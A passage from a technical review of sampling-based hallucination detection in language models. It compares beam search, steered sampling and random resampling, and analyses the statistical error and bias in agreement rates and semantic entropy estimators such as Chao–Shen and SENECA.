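The gains are small relative to the reported uncertainties of about 0.02 to 0.07 per figure, but they all favor beam search. For Gemma 3 4B base, beam search raised the average AUROC of dissimilarity from 0.836 to 0.848. Four other scores that compare the judged answer with the candidates also did at least as well with beam search on every model. On Gemma 3 4B instruct, ordinary semantic entropy did better than dissimilarity with beam search, so switching to beam search didn't make up for a less suitable score.

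Semantic entropy appeared to gain more from beam search, rising from 0.401 to 0.472 on Gemma 3 4B base. But the beam search version used a weighted formula, while the random-sample version used an unweighted one like that from 2023, so some of the gain may come from the better formula.

Another experiment casts doubt on the theoretical explanation for the gains. Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the probability weights with equal weights, which by their reasoning should give unlikely candidates too much influence. The PRR for dissimilarity fell slightly in three of four tests, for example from 0.771 to 0.765 for Gemma 3 4B base on TriviaQA. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B base on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.623 to 0.668. With equal weights, the score no longer estimates the model's own disagreement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the judged answer with ten different alternatives,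 more than from estimating probabilities more accurately.

On TriviaQA, beam search reached most of its accuracy with three to five candidates, while random sampling improved more slowly and stayed below it. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, two candidates were enough. A single candidate is useless because it is the same as the greedy answer. Beam search's advantage over random sampling shrank as answers got longer and was negligible from about seven tokens. Long texts have many possible wordings, so random samples repeat each other less, and ten candidates probably cover a smaller part of the distribution.

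An appendix compares beam search with sampling at six temperatures on 500 questions from TriviaQA and CoQA. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for dissimilarity.

| Candidates | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.771 | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.502 |
| Sampling, T = 0.7 | 0.703 | 0.455 | 0.561 | 0.451 |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.468 | 0.588 | 0.418 |
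| Sampling, T = 1.0 | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.599 | 0.431 |
| Sampling, T = 1.2 | 0.733 | 0.435 | 0.610 | 0.391 |
| Sampling, T = 1.5 | 0.718 | 0.406 | 0.555 | 0.397 |
| Sampling, T = 1.7 | 0.680 | 0.372 | 0.569 | 0.304 |

Beam search did better than sampling at every temperature in all four columns. Its lead over the best temperature was 0.05 to 0.09 on CoQA but only 0.01 to 0.03 on TriviaQA, a gap small enough to be chance with so few questions.

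Fadeeva and colleagues reweighted each sample by $p(y \mid x)^{1-1/T}$ to cancel the effect of temperature, so the rows for different temperatures don't show which temperature suits an ordinary agreement score. At T = 1 the weights are equal, but at T = 0.5 an answer with a probability of 0.05 counts 12 times as much as one with a probability of 0.6. The correction is exact only for one-token answers, because temperature is applied to each token separately.

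They also tried a mixture that takes some candidates from beam search and samples the rest at random from the remaining answers. The random candidates share the probability not covered by the beam, which addresses the main weakness of beam search. The mixture had the highest PRR for dissimilarity in three of the four columns, reaching 0.655 for Llama on TriviaQA. But the best proportion was different each time, and with nine proportions to choose from, the top result is partly luck. They recommend plain beam search as the default.

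Beam search needs the model's token probabilities at every step to choose the candidates and weight them. Fadeeva and colleagues say the uncertainty estimate requires "essentially" no extra computation, but this is true only when the system already uses beam search to produce its answer. They suggest that users without access to the probabilities could estimate them from repeated samples, though that would bring back the random error that beam search avoids.

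Reasoning models are a poor fit even with full access. Their intermediate text is far longer than seven tokens, and ten candidates would probably differ more often in the wording of an argument than in its conclusion.

### Steering samples towards other meanings

Beam search returns answers that always differ in wording but may share a meaning, so "sixth", "6" and "6th" can take up three of the ten places. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) search directly for answers that differ in meaning. Their method starts from one answer, replaces a word important to its meaning and has the model generate the rest.

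To choose the replacement, the program gives the answer to an entailment model twice, as both statements in a comparison. The entailment model naturally finds that the answer entails itself. The program then calculates how each token's vector would have to change for the result to become a contradiction. Three scores follow for each possible swap:

- The attribution score measures how much the original token contributes to the meaning.
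- The substitution score measures whether the new token changes the vector in the direction of a contradiction.
- The importance score is the probability that the language model itself gives the new token at that point.

The program averages the three scores and makes the highest-ranked swap. It keeps the text before the new token, and the model regenerates the text after it in the usual way. To get more answers, the program works through the remaining swaps in ranked order.

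In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes nothing important, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning. What the model writes after "Schweitzer" can help show whether it knows the answer. If it is unsure, it may continue with "proposed the theory of relativity". If it knows the answer, it may write that Einstein, not Schweitzer, proposed the theory, restoring the original meaning.

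In another example, random sampling missed an error. A model was asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed and answered July 4, 1776, which the test counts as wrong. All five random samples gave the same date. The five steered answers gave five other dates, the first being August 2, when most delegates signed.

On CoQA, steering produced 74% more semantic clusters by the tenth output than random sampling at its best temperature.

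Samples need reweighting when a program forces the model to produce alternatives, because it will find some even when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a model gives two names probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The first answer uses the likely name, and the second, steered away from the first, uses the other. Counting them equally gives an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two answers, although the true value is 0.20.

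Importance sampling corrects for this. If the program draws answers from a distribution $q$ instead of the model's own distribution $p$, it weights each one by $p/q$:

$$p(C_k) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{y^{(n)} \in C_k\}\,\frac{p(y^{(n)} \mid x)}{q(y^{(n)} \mid x)}$$

For a steered answer, Aichberger and colleagues take this ratio to be the probability the model assigned to the substituted token. In the example, the second name gets a weight of 0.05 and the first answer a weight of 1. After rescaling, the entropy is 0.19, close to the true value. The simple form of the ratio depends on an assumption about where in the answer the program swaps the token. Aichberger and colleagues call this a strong assumption that needs further investigation.

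**Effect of steering on detection.** The tests used OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and ten outputs per question. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four model sizes. The first column of results uses the unweighted formula from 2023, and the other two use a corrected version of semantic entropy.

| Dataset | Random samples, 2023 formula | Random samples, corrected formula | Steered samples, corrected formula |
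|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.405–0.512 | 0.781–0.896 | 0.881–0.956 |
| CoQA | 0.717–0.745 | 0.744–0.767 | 0.744–0.768 |
| TriviaQA | 0.781–0.824 | 0.804–0.838 | 0.809–0.845 |

Steering helped most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, with gains of 0.06 to 0.10. On TriviaQA the gains were below 0.01. On CoQA the results differed by at most 0.005, and one model did slightly worse, despite the 74% increase in clusters. Finding more meanings improves detection only if those meanings carry more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. Correcting the formula made a larger difference than steering on all three datasets.

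Steering also saves computation, because the model doesn't have to regenerate the text before the swap. Aichberger and colleagues measured savings of at least 15% on TruthfulQA, 21% on TriviaQA and 33% on CoQA. But the method requires even more access to the model than beam search does. The program has to read the token probabilities, make the model continue from an altered text, and match the language model's vocabulary to the entailment model's.

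## How far a small sample can misstate agreement

Most detectors still draw their resamples at random, so a handful of answers can agree more or less often than a large sample would. The size of this error follows from simple probability.

### The error in an agreement rate

Suppose each resample supports the judged answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $x_n$ be 1 if resample $n$ supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of $x_n$ is $p$. Because $x_n^2 = x_n$, its variance is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of supporting resamples has variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by N gives the agreement rate $\hat p$ and divides the variance by $N^2$:

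$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The rate is correct on average, and its standard error is the square root of this variance. At $p = 0.7$ the standard error is 0.20 for five resamples, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for twenty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many resamples, so reducing it to 0.05 would take 84.

The standard error is largest when $p$ is 0.5. The same upper limit applies to graded similarity scores, which Fadeeva and colleagues used in their comparison with beam search. With ten resamples, the standard error of an average similarity is therefore at most 0.16.

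The usual confidence interval for an agreement rate, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, with the standard error estimated from that same rate. It works badly for small samples. If all ten resamples agree, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. At a true rate of 0.95, that happens 60% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 40% of the time (its coverage). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares alternatives and reports that the Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of 95%, while coverage for the Agresti–Coull interval, which the paper prefers, never falls below 92.5%. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.40 to 0.89 when seven of ten resamples agree, and 0.60 to 0.98 when nine agree.

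### Disagreement that a small sample misses

If a model gives the judged answer 70% of the time, all five resamples will match it with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%. With ten resamples, the probability falls to 3%. The table shows how often a detector would find no disagreement.

| True agreement | 5 resamples | 10 resamples | 20 resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
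| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Ten resamples therefore rarely miss serious uncertainty but often miss a one-in-ten alternative.

The calculation can also run the other way, from a unanimous sample to the disagreement it leaves possible. If the true disagreement rate is $d$, the chance of seeing none in N resamples is $(1-d)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the sample at the 95% level:

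$$d_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

The limit is 45% after five agreeing resamples, 26% after ten and 14% after twenty. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applies the same formula to a comparison of two ways of running an agent. Their outcomes matched on all 26 distinct tasks, but the true rate of difference could still be up to 10.9%.

The 26% is a limit, not a likely value. The chance that a unanimous sample is misleading depends on how consistently the model answers the other questions. Suppose it gives the same answer 99% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 70% of the time on the rest, the uncertain group. About 4% of the questions with five agreeing resamples would come from the uncertain group, and under 1% of those with ten. If that group were larger, or its agreement closer to 90%, many more of its questions would produce unanimous samples.

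### Questions ranked the wrong way

A detector that only has to rank questions can tolerate errors in its scores as long as they don't change the order. If two questions have true agreement of 0.9 and 0.6 and each is resampled five times, both get the same number of supporting resamples in 16% of runs, and the question with lower true agreement gets more in 6%.

| Resamples per question | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
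|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 92% | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Questions are much harder to separate when their true agreement is closer. With true agreement of 0.8 and 0.7, five resamples per question rank the two correctly only half the time, tie them 27% of the time and reverse them 23% of the time.

These mistakes lower AUROC. If every right answer had a true agreement of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.6, exact scores would give an AUROC of 1. The average AUROC would be 0.86 with five resamples, 0.95 with ten and 0.99 with twenty. Real questions vary more than this, and some wrong answers have higher true agreement than some right ones, so even exact scores would give an AUROC below 1.

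### Tied scores and thresholds

Five resamples allow only six agreement rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Semantic entropy computed by counting has seven possible values, one for each combination of group sizes that five answers can form. In practice most questions share one or two of these values. Sethi checked a model's answers to 60 school-level maths problems against three resamples each, and the agreement rate was below 1 on only two problems. Four of the 60 answers were wrong, including those two. The other two wrong answers tied with all the right ones, so the AUROC was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.

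With so many ties, how they are handled can change a published result. In another of Sethi's datasets, with 50 problems, counting ties as half raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.919 for four samples and from 0.926 to 0.945 for eight. Keeping the 30 most consistent answers appeared to give 100% accuracy with four samples, but the cut-off fell inside a group of eight tied answers, and the program had kept whichever came first in the file. Depending on the order, the accuracy could have been as low as 96.7%, and a random order would give 99.2% on average. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), which uses a three-valued score, also averages over random choices within a tied group and warns that sorting ties by correctness would inflate the results.

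Ties also limit which false-alarm rates a threshold can reach. Assume again that each answer is resampled five times, and that true agreement is 0.9 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones.

| Flag the answer if | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 of 5 agree | 41% | 92% |
| At most 3 of 5 agree | 8% | 66% |
| At most 2 of 5 agree | 1% | 32% |

No threshold matches the target of a reviewer who can accept false alarms on 5% of right answers. The strict rule flags less than half that share, and the next rule flags more than 5%. Flagging a random 57% of the answers with exactly three supporting resamples would meet the target and catch 51% of the wrong answers, but it would treat otherwise identical cases differently at random. Breaking ties with another signal, such as token probabilities, is better if the provider reports them.

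With only one resample there is nothing to choose. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out that a two-valued score has a single useful operating point, so its AUROC depends only on the detection rate and the false-alarm rate there:

$$AUROC = \frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

In the example, one resample contradicts 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, for an AUROC of 0.65.

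The largest groups of tied scores are usually at full agreement. Pawar and colleagues found that between 39% and 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. No threshold above zero can catch those answers, and a threshold at zero flags every question. Dataset size also limits their false-alarm budgets of 1% to 15%, since a 1% budget on a dataset with 100 right answers allows only one false alarm.

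A threshold chosen at one sample count doesn't carry over to another. The table shows the results of applying two fixed rules to the same two kinds of answer.

| Resamples | Under 80% agree: right / wrong answers flagged | Any disagreement: right / wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% / 78% | 27% / 78% |
| 5 | 8% / 66% | 41% / 92% |
| 10 | 7% / 83% | 65% / 99% |
| 20 | 4% / 95% | 88% / 100% |

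Flagging any disagreement produces more than twice as many false alarms with twenty resamples as with five, even though each score is more accurate. Under the 80% rule, going from three resamples to five reduces both columns, because three resamples can't produce an agreement rate between 67% and 100%, so the rule flags any disagreement. Semantic entropy also changes with the number of samples because the plug-in estimate is too low on average when there are few, as *SENECA* (2026) explains. A developer who changes N therefore needs to reset the threshold on labelled questions. Even at the same N, a threshold set on one group of questions can flag a different share of another, so *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* reports the rate it actually achieved.

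### Averages over all pairs

Some detectors compare every resample with every other. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, for example, averages similarity over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Ten resamples give 45 pairs, compared with ten if each resample is compared only with a judged answer. But the 45 pairs provide less evidence than 45 independent comparisons would, because each resample appears in nine of them. If nine answers match and the tenth is different, that one answer lowers the pairwise agreement rate from 1 to 0.8.

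*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) gives the general variance of an average over all pairs. For matches between semantic clusters with probabilities $p_k$, let $A = \sum_k p_k^2$ be the chance that two resamples match and $B = \sum_k p_k^3$ the chance that three do. The formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\Big[A(1-A) + 2(N-2)(B-A^2)\Big]$$

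The part with $A(1-A)$ is the variance that $N(N-1)/2$ independent comparisons would have. The rest comes from pairs that share a resample.

Suppose the true probabilities of the four years in the Tay Bridge example are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $A$ is 0.36 and $B$ is 0.154. With ten resamples, the independent part of the variance is 0.0051 and the shared part is 0.0087, which gives a standard error of 0.117. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 0.072, but they carry only as much information as about 17 independent comparisons.

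The 45 pairs from ten answers carry even less information when the model is fairly sure of its answer. With answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the standard error of the agreement rate is 0.163, about what six independent comparisons would give. Doubling N to 20 more than quadruples the number of pairs but reduces the standard error only to 0.115, roughly the usual gain from doubling a sample.

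Comparing pairs of resamples instead of using a judged answer brings little benefit here. If that question and one with answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are each resampled ten times, their pairwise agreement rates differ by 0.435 on average, with a standard error of 0.193. Their rates of agreement with the most probable answer differ by 0.4, with a standard error of 0.184. Both differences are a little over twice their standard errors, but the pairwise method needs 45 comparisons per question, and that number grows with the square of N.

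The jackknife estimates the error without the true probabilities, by recomputing the agreement rate with each resample left out in turn. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used it when measuring how similar separate runs of a multi-model conversation were, leaving out whole runs instead of pairs. The estimated error fell with each run added. For the ten Tay Bridge resamples, which split 5, 3, 1 and 1, the pairwise rate is 13/45, or 0.29. Leaving out a resample from the largest cluster lowers it to 0.25, and leaving out one of the single answers raises it to 0.36. The ten recomputed rates give a standard error of 0.13, almost twice the 0.07 that 45 independent pairs would suggest. Like the Wald interval, the jackknife fails when all the resamples agree, because leaving one out doesn't change the rate.

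Some pairwise scores also include each answer's comparison with itself. The version that Fadeeva and colleagues tested divides by $N^2$, so the dissimilarity is 0.9 for ten answers that all disagree and 0.8 for five. This doesn't affect ranking at a fixed $N$, but it is one more reason to reset the threshold when $N$ changes.

### Variation measured between runs

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, 2025) measured how much AUROC depends on which resamples a program draws. For each pairing of three models with four datasets, they stored 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions and tested detectors on 800 of those questions. For plug-in semantic entropy, the 95% intervals ranged from ±0.005 to ±0.032 with two resamples and from ±0.002 to ±0.021 with five. With Llama-3.2 on SVAMP, the AUROC was 0.761 ± 0.032 with two and 0.860 ± 0.010 with five. A score based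 on the likelihood of the judged answer, which needs no resamples, had an interval of ±0.000. The intervals therefore appear to exclude uncertainty from the choice of questions, which would be about ±0.03 for an AUROC of 0.75 on 800 evenly divided questions. They also describe the average of repeated draws, so a single run would vary more.

These intervals are narrow compared with the error in a single agreement rate because AUROC combines hundreds of questions, so many of the random errors cancel. Misranked pairs still lower AUROC by a similar amount in every run. A detector can therefore have a very stable AUROC while its verdict on any particular question changes from run to run.

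The system in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) sends a question to another model when the resamples don't agree well enough, and it sent on close to 45.5% of questions in every run. The paper takes this as proof that agreement is a stable property of the model and not a product of random sampling. But a stable total doesn't show that the same questions were sent on each time. If a coin toss had decided every case, the share among 500 questions would still have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. The paper also repeated a vote over five samples at T = 0.7 on 181 difficult questions. For its most variable model, the accuracy of the chosen answers, which doesn't measure error detection, ranged from 0.188 to 0.265 over five runs.

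Published error figures don't always measure variation between draws. Fadeeva and colleagues write that random sampling causes considerable variance from run to run, but the ± values beside their main results probably reflect mostly the choice of test questions. Beam search gives the same candidates every time, yet its ± values are about as large as those for random sampling (0.022 and 0.021 for the dissimilarity score on Gemma 3 4B base).

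When Pawar and colleagues reran GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC of plain semantic entropy changed by at most 0.04 on the five larger datasets they repeated, but rose from 0.475 to 0.562 on the one with 30 questions. They calculated the two sets of figures slightly differently, which by itself shifts most results by 0.01 to 0.02. The stability on the larger datasets isn't very reassuring, because most of those AUROCs were close to 0.5 both times, and an AUROC has little room to vary when the entropy is zero for nearly every question.

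Rerunning a test can change the answer being judged as well as the resamples. Sethi sent identical requests at temperature 0 and got different answers on one of the 60 problems. That problem was the only one on which any tested method improved on the original answer, so Sethi attributes the improvement to the service's inconsistency. To avoid mistaking this kind of variation for a real difference, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) simulates 100 contests between each pair of methods, drawing each AUROC from its estimated range of error, instead of ranking methods by single AUROC figures.

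### Errors in comparing the answers

A larger sample reduces the error from random draws but not the error of the model that decides whether two answers match. Suppose this comparison model recognises a real match with probability $s$ and wrongly accepts a mismatch with probability $f$. As N grows, the agreement rate approaches

$$p' = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

instead of $p$. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true agreement of 0.9 appears as 0.815 and one of 0.6 as 0.56, however many resamples the program draws. If the error rates were the same for every question, the order of the questions would survive and a new threshold would be enough to correct for them. In practice they depend on the wording, so some questions lose far more than others.

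*Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives the example of a model asked how many students became heroes, which might answer "These three became heroes" or name the three students. Both answers convey the same number, but an entailment model gave them a similarity of 0.015. If the language model used each form half the time, about half the resamples would seem to contradict the judged answer. Increasing the resamples from five to a hundred would make the measured rate more stable, but it would settle near 0.5 even though the answers agree.

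Fadeeva and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the comparison model. With ten random samples from Gemma 3 4B base, the average PRR of the dissimilarity score was 0.630 when an entailment model compared the answers and 0.567 when a model trained to rate sentence similarity did. On the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge, the same change lowered it from 0.545 to 0.421. A developer can separate this effect from chance variation in the samples by storing the answers. Running another comparison model on them shows how much the comparison matters, and drawing new answers while keeping the comparison model shows how much is due to chance.

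## Why semantic entropy comes out too low, and how it is corrected

Counting the meanings in ten sampled answers gives a semantic entropy that is too low on average, mainly because ten answers often miss some of the rarer meanings the model could have produced. An agreement rate from ten resamples doesn't have this bias, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Several corrections bring the entropy closer to its true value, but they improve the detection of wrong answers much less.

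### Meanings that the sample misses

Suppose a model gives two answers with different meanings equally often, and a program draws two resamples. The true entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The plug-in estimate treats the observed shares as the true probabilities. Half the time the resamples differ, and the estimate is also 0.69. The other half they match, so one meaning goes unseen and the estimate is 0. The estimate therefore averages 0.35, even though the observed shares are right on average.

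Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, attribute the underestimate to the concavity of the entropy function, which makes random errors in the shares lower the entropy more than they raise it.

If the true probabilities in the Tay Bridge example are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the true entropy is 1.17. Each of the two rare years has a 35% chance of being absent from ten resamples, and at least one of them is absent 59% of the time. The plug-in estimate averages 0.83 with five resamples, 1.00 with ten and 1.09 with twenty.

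A standard approximation for the average error, or bias, uses only the number of possible meanings K and the number of resamples N:

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

The approximate bias for four meanings and ten resamples is −0.15 nats, close to the actual −0.17 in the Tay Bridge example. Paninski (2003) proves in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that, for any sample size, the bias lies between $-\ln(1+(K-1)/N)$ and 0, and is 0 only if a single outcome is possible. The lower limit for the Tay Bridge question is −0.26 nats.

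The approximation needs many more resamples than meanings. For 100 equally likely meanings and ten resamples, it gives a bias of −4.95, which is impossible because the true entropy is 4.61 and an entropy estimate can't be negative. The actual bias is −2.36, just inside Paninski's limit of −2.39. The approximation can also fail with few meanings if most are very rare. For four meanings with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and again ten resamples, it gives −0.15, but the actual bias is −0.07.

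The obvious remedy is to add the bias back, but a program doesn't know K. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) therefore defines the Miller–Madow correction using the number of clusters observed. This correction is least adequate where the bias is largest. If all ten resamples differ, it adds 0.45 nats, although the estimate in the 100-meaning example is more than 2 nats too low. Paninski shows that the correction recovers only half a nat when samples are extremely scarce. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the plug-in estimate becomes reliable for every distribution only when samples far outnumber categories.

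### Estimating the unseen share

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a small catch, and they use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers. It estimates coverage, the total probability of the meanings that have already appeared. If $f_1$ is the number of clusters that contain exactly one resample, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{N}$$

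We can see why by setting aside one of the resamples at random. Its meaning is absent from the rest only if it was alone in its cluster, which has probability $f_1/N$. This fraction is therefore a reasonable guess at how often one more answer would bring a new meaning.

Suppose ten resamples form clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three clusters have a single member, so the estimated coverage is 0.7. Dividing the five observed meanings by 0.7 gives an estimated total of about 7.1. This is probably too low, because about two unseen meanings would then share a probability of 0.3, making each more likely than the meanings that appeared once. The division is exact only if all meanings are equally likely.

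The Chao–Shen correction uses coverage to adjust the entropy. It multiplies each observed share $\hat p_k$ by the coverage, which leaves room for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_k \frac{\hat C\hat p_k \ln(\hat C\hat p_k)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_k)^N}$$

Dividing each meaning's term by the probability that the meaning appears in the sample compensates for similarly likely meanings that didn't appear. If a meaning had a 50% chance of appearing, its term is doubled when it does.

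| Cluster size | Observed share | Adjusted share | Chance of appearing | Plug-in term | Chao–Shen term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 99% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1 (each of three) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The terms add up to 1.81 nats, compared with 1.36 for the plug-in estimate and 1.56 with the Miller–Madow correction. Nearly all of the increase comes from the three answers that each appeared only once.

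The correction therefore depends heavily on how many answers are alone in their cluster. If there are none, coverage is 1 and the entropy hardly changes. If all ten resamples fall into one cluster, the entropy stays at exactly zero. If all ten differ in meaning, coverage is 0 and the formula breaks down. Arora and colleagues then count one fewer single answer, which sets coverage at 0.1. This convention determines the resulting estimate of 4.82 nats, which is more than twice the plug-in value of 2.30.

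The correction can also make a good estimate worse. The Tay Bridge resamples, in clusters of 5, 3, 1 and 1, happen to match the assumed probabilities exactly, so the plug-in estimate of 1.17 is right and the Chao–Shen estimate of 1.45 is too high. The correction can increase the error from a clustering mistake as well. If ten answers mean the same but the program wrongly puts one in its own cluster, the plug-in entropy is 0.33 instead of 0, and the correction raises it to 0.53.

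Arora and colleagues found that most corrections beat the plug-in estimate on word frequencies in five languages, but their smallest samples had 100 words. With less data, a failure may be hard to notice. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied several corrections to mutual information, a related quantity that can't be negative. When few samples coincided, Miller–Madow gave values as low as −3.17 bits. That error is obvious, but the paper warns that coverage-based corrections "fail silently".

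### A hybrid estimator

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues adapted the Chao–Shen estimator to language models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (released 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They combined the Good–Turing count of meanings with $U_{EigV}$, a graded count from *Generating with Confidence*.

The graded count needs no clusters. An entailment model estimates how likely each resample is to entail each other one, and the program treats these probabilities as the strengths of links in a network. It then calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a matrix that describes the network (its normalized Laplacian):

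$$U_{EigV} = \sum_i \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i)$$

If the resamples form three groups with full links inside each group and none between them, the result is 3. Partial links give fractional counts. For example, two answers that entail each other with probability 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings, assuming each fully entails itself.

The hybrid count is the larger of the Good–Turing and graded counts, or the graded count if every resample is in its own cluster. The hybrid entropy uses the Chao–Shen formula, with coverage equal to the observed number of clusters divided by the hybrid count.

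McCabe and colleagues tested it on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO. They created POTATO for this test from 131 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven." They drew ten resamples at T = 1.0 and compared each estimate with an entropy calculated from 100. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the models.

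| Dataset | Gemma-3-12B: plug-in / Chao–Shen / hybrid | Mistral-7B: plug-in / Chao–Shen / hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.59 / 0.46 / 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 1.37 / 0.86 / 0.68 |
| POTATO | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.24 | 1.71 / 0.94 / 0.71 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 / 1.10 / 0.69 | 2.04 / 1.31 / 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ with Gemma-3-12B, its squared error was 0.69, down from 1.79, which reduces the typical error from 1.34 to 0.83 nats. That is still large, since semantic entropy estimated by counting ten answers can't exceed 2.30 nats.

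Weighting clusters by the token probabilities of their answers doesn't remove the bias, because it reweights only the meanings that have appeared in the sample. McCabe and colleagues found that this weighting gave almost the same distribution as counting answers, and the entropy was too low by a similar amount.

### Whether 100 samples give the true entropy

Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy for a question, so the errors in the table are differences from an estimate based on more samples. McCabe and colleagues defend this choice by showing that each further group of ten samples adds less information than the last, and that the gain levels off well before 100 samples.

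That makes the reference good enough for questions with a few plausible answers, but it is weaker for questions like the Beethoven one, because when there are many rare meanings, the measured entropy can keep rising slightly as samples are added. If a model spread its answers evenly over 100 meanings, an entropy counted from 100 samples would be about 0.57 nats too low on average. Measured against that reference, an estimator that gave exactly the right value would appear to have a squared error of about 0.33.

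This probably doesn't change the order of the methods. Most of the ten-sample estimates are below the reference, so if the true value is higher still, the plug-in estimate is still the furthest from it and all the errors are larger than reported. However, the reference may be too high if the clustering method, which McCabe and colleagues used for both the estimates and the reference, often separates answers that agree.

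In some cases in the comparison, the hybrid estimate was too high, because a rare answer that happened to appear early looked like evidence of many more answers. For three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B gave only two meanings in 100 samples, and both appeared in the first ten. The reference entropy was below 0.05, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times as high.

### SENECA

In May 2026 McCabe and Huang published another estimator in *SENECA*, which replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability. If the true probabilities were known, the probability that a sample of N is expected to miss would be $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^N$. But adjusting the observed shares requires knowing how much is missing in the first place. SENECA looks for a value $m$ that is consistent with itself:

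$$m = (1-m)\sum_k \hat p_k\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_k\big)^N + m\left(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\right)^N$$

The first part covers the observed meanings, with their shares multiplied by $1-m$. The second covers $\nu$ unseen meanings that divide $m$ equally, where $\nu$ is estimated separately. The program then uses $1-m$ as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

For the clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a standard ecological formula gives 1.5 unseen meanings. The solution is then $m = 0.18$, well below the Good–Turing value of 0.30. The entropy is still 1.79, almost the same as the Chao–Shen result. Both methods divide each term by its chance of appearing, which accounts for most of the increase over 1.36.

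McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 artificial distributions whose true entropy is known. The table shows the root mean squared error with ten samples for two of the eight families of distributions. In the uneven family, each category's probability falls steeply with its rank, and the most common category has roughly half of the total probability.

| Distribution | Plug-in | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
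|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 2 to 10 categories | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Even, 20 to 50 categories | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Uneven, 2 to 10 categories | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uneven, 20 to 50 categories | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

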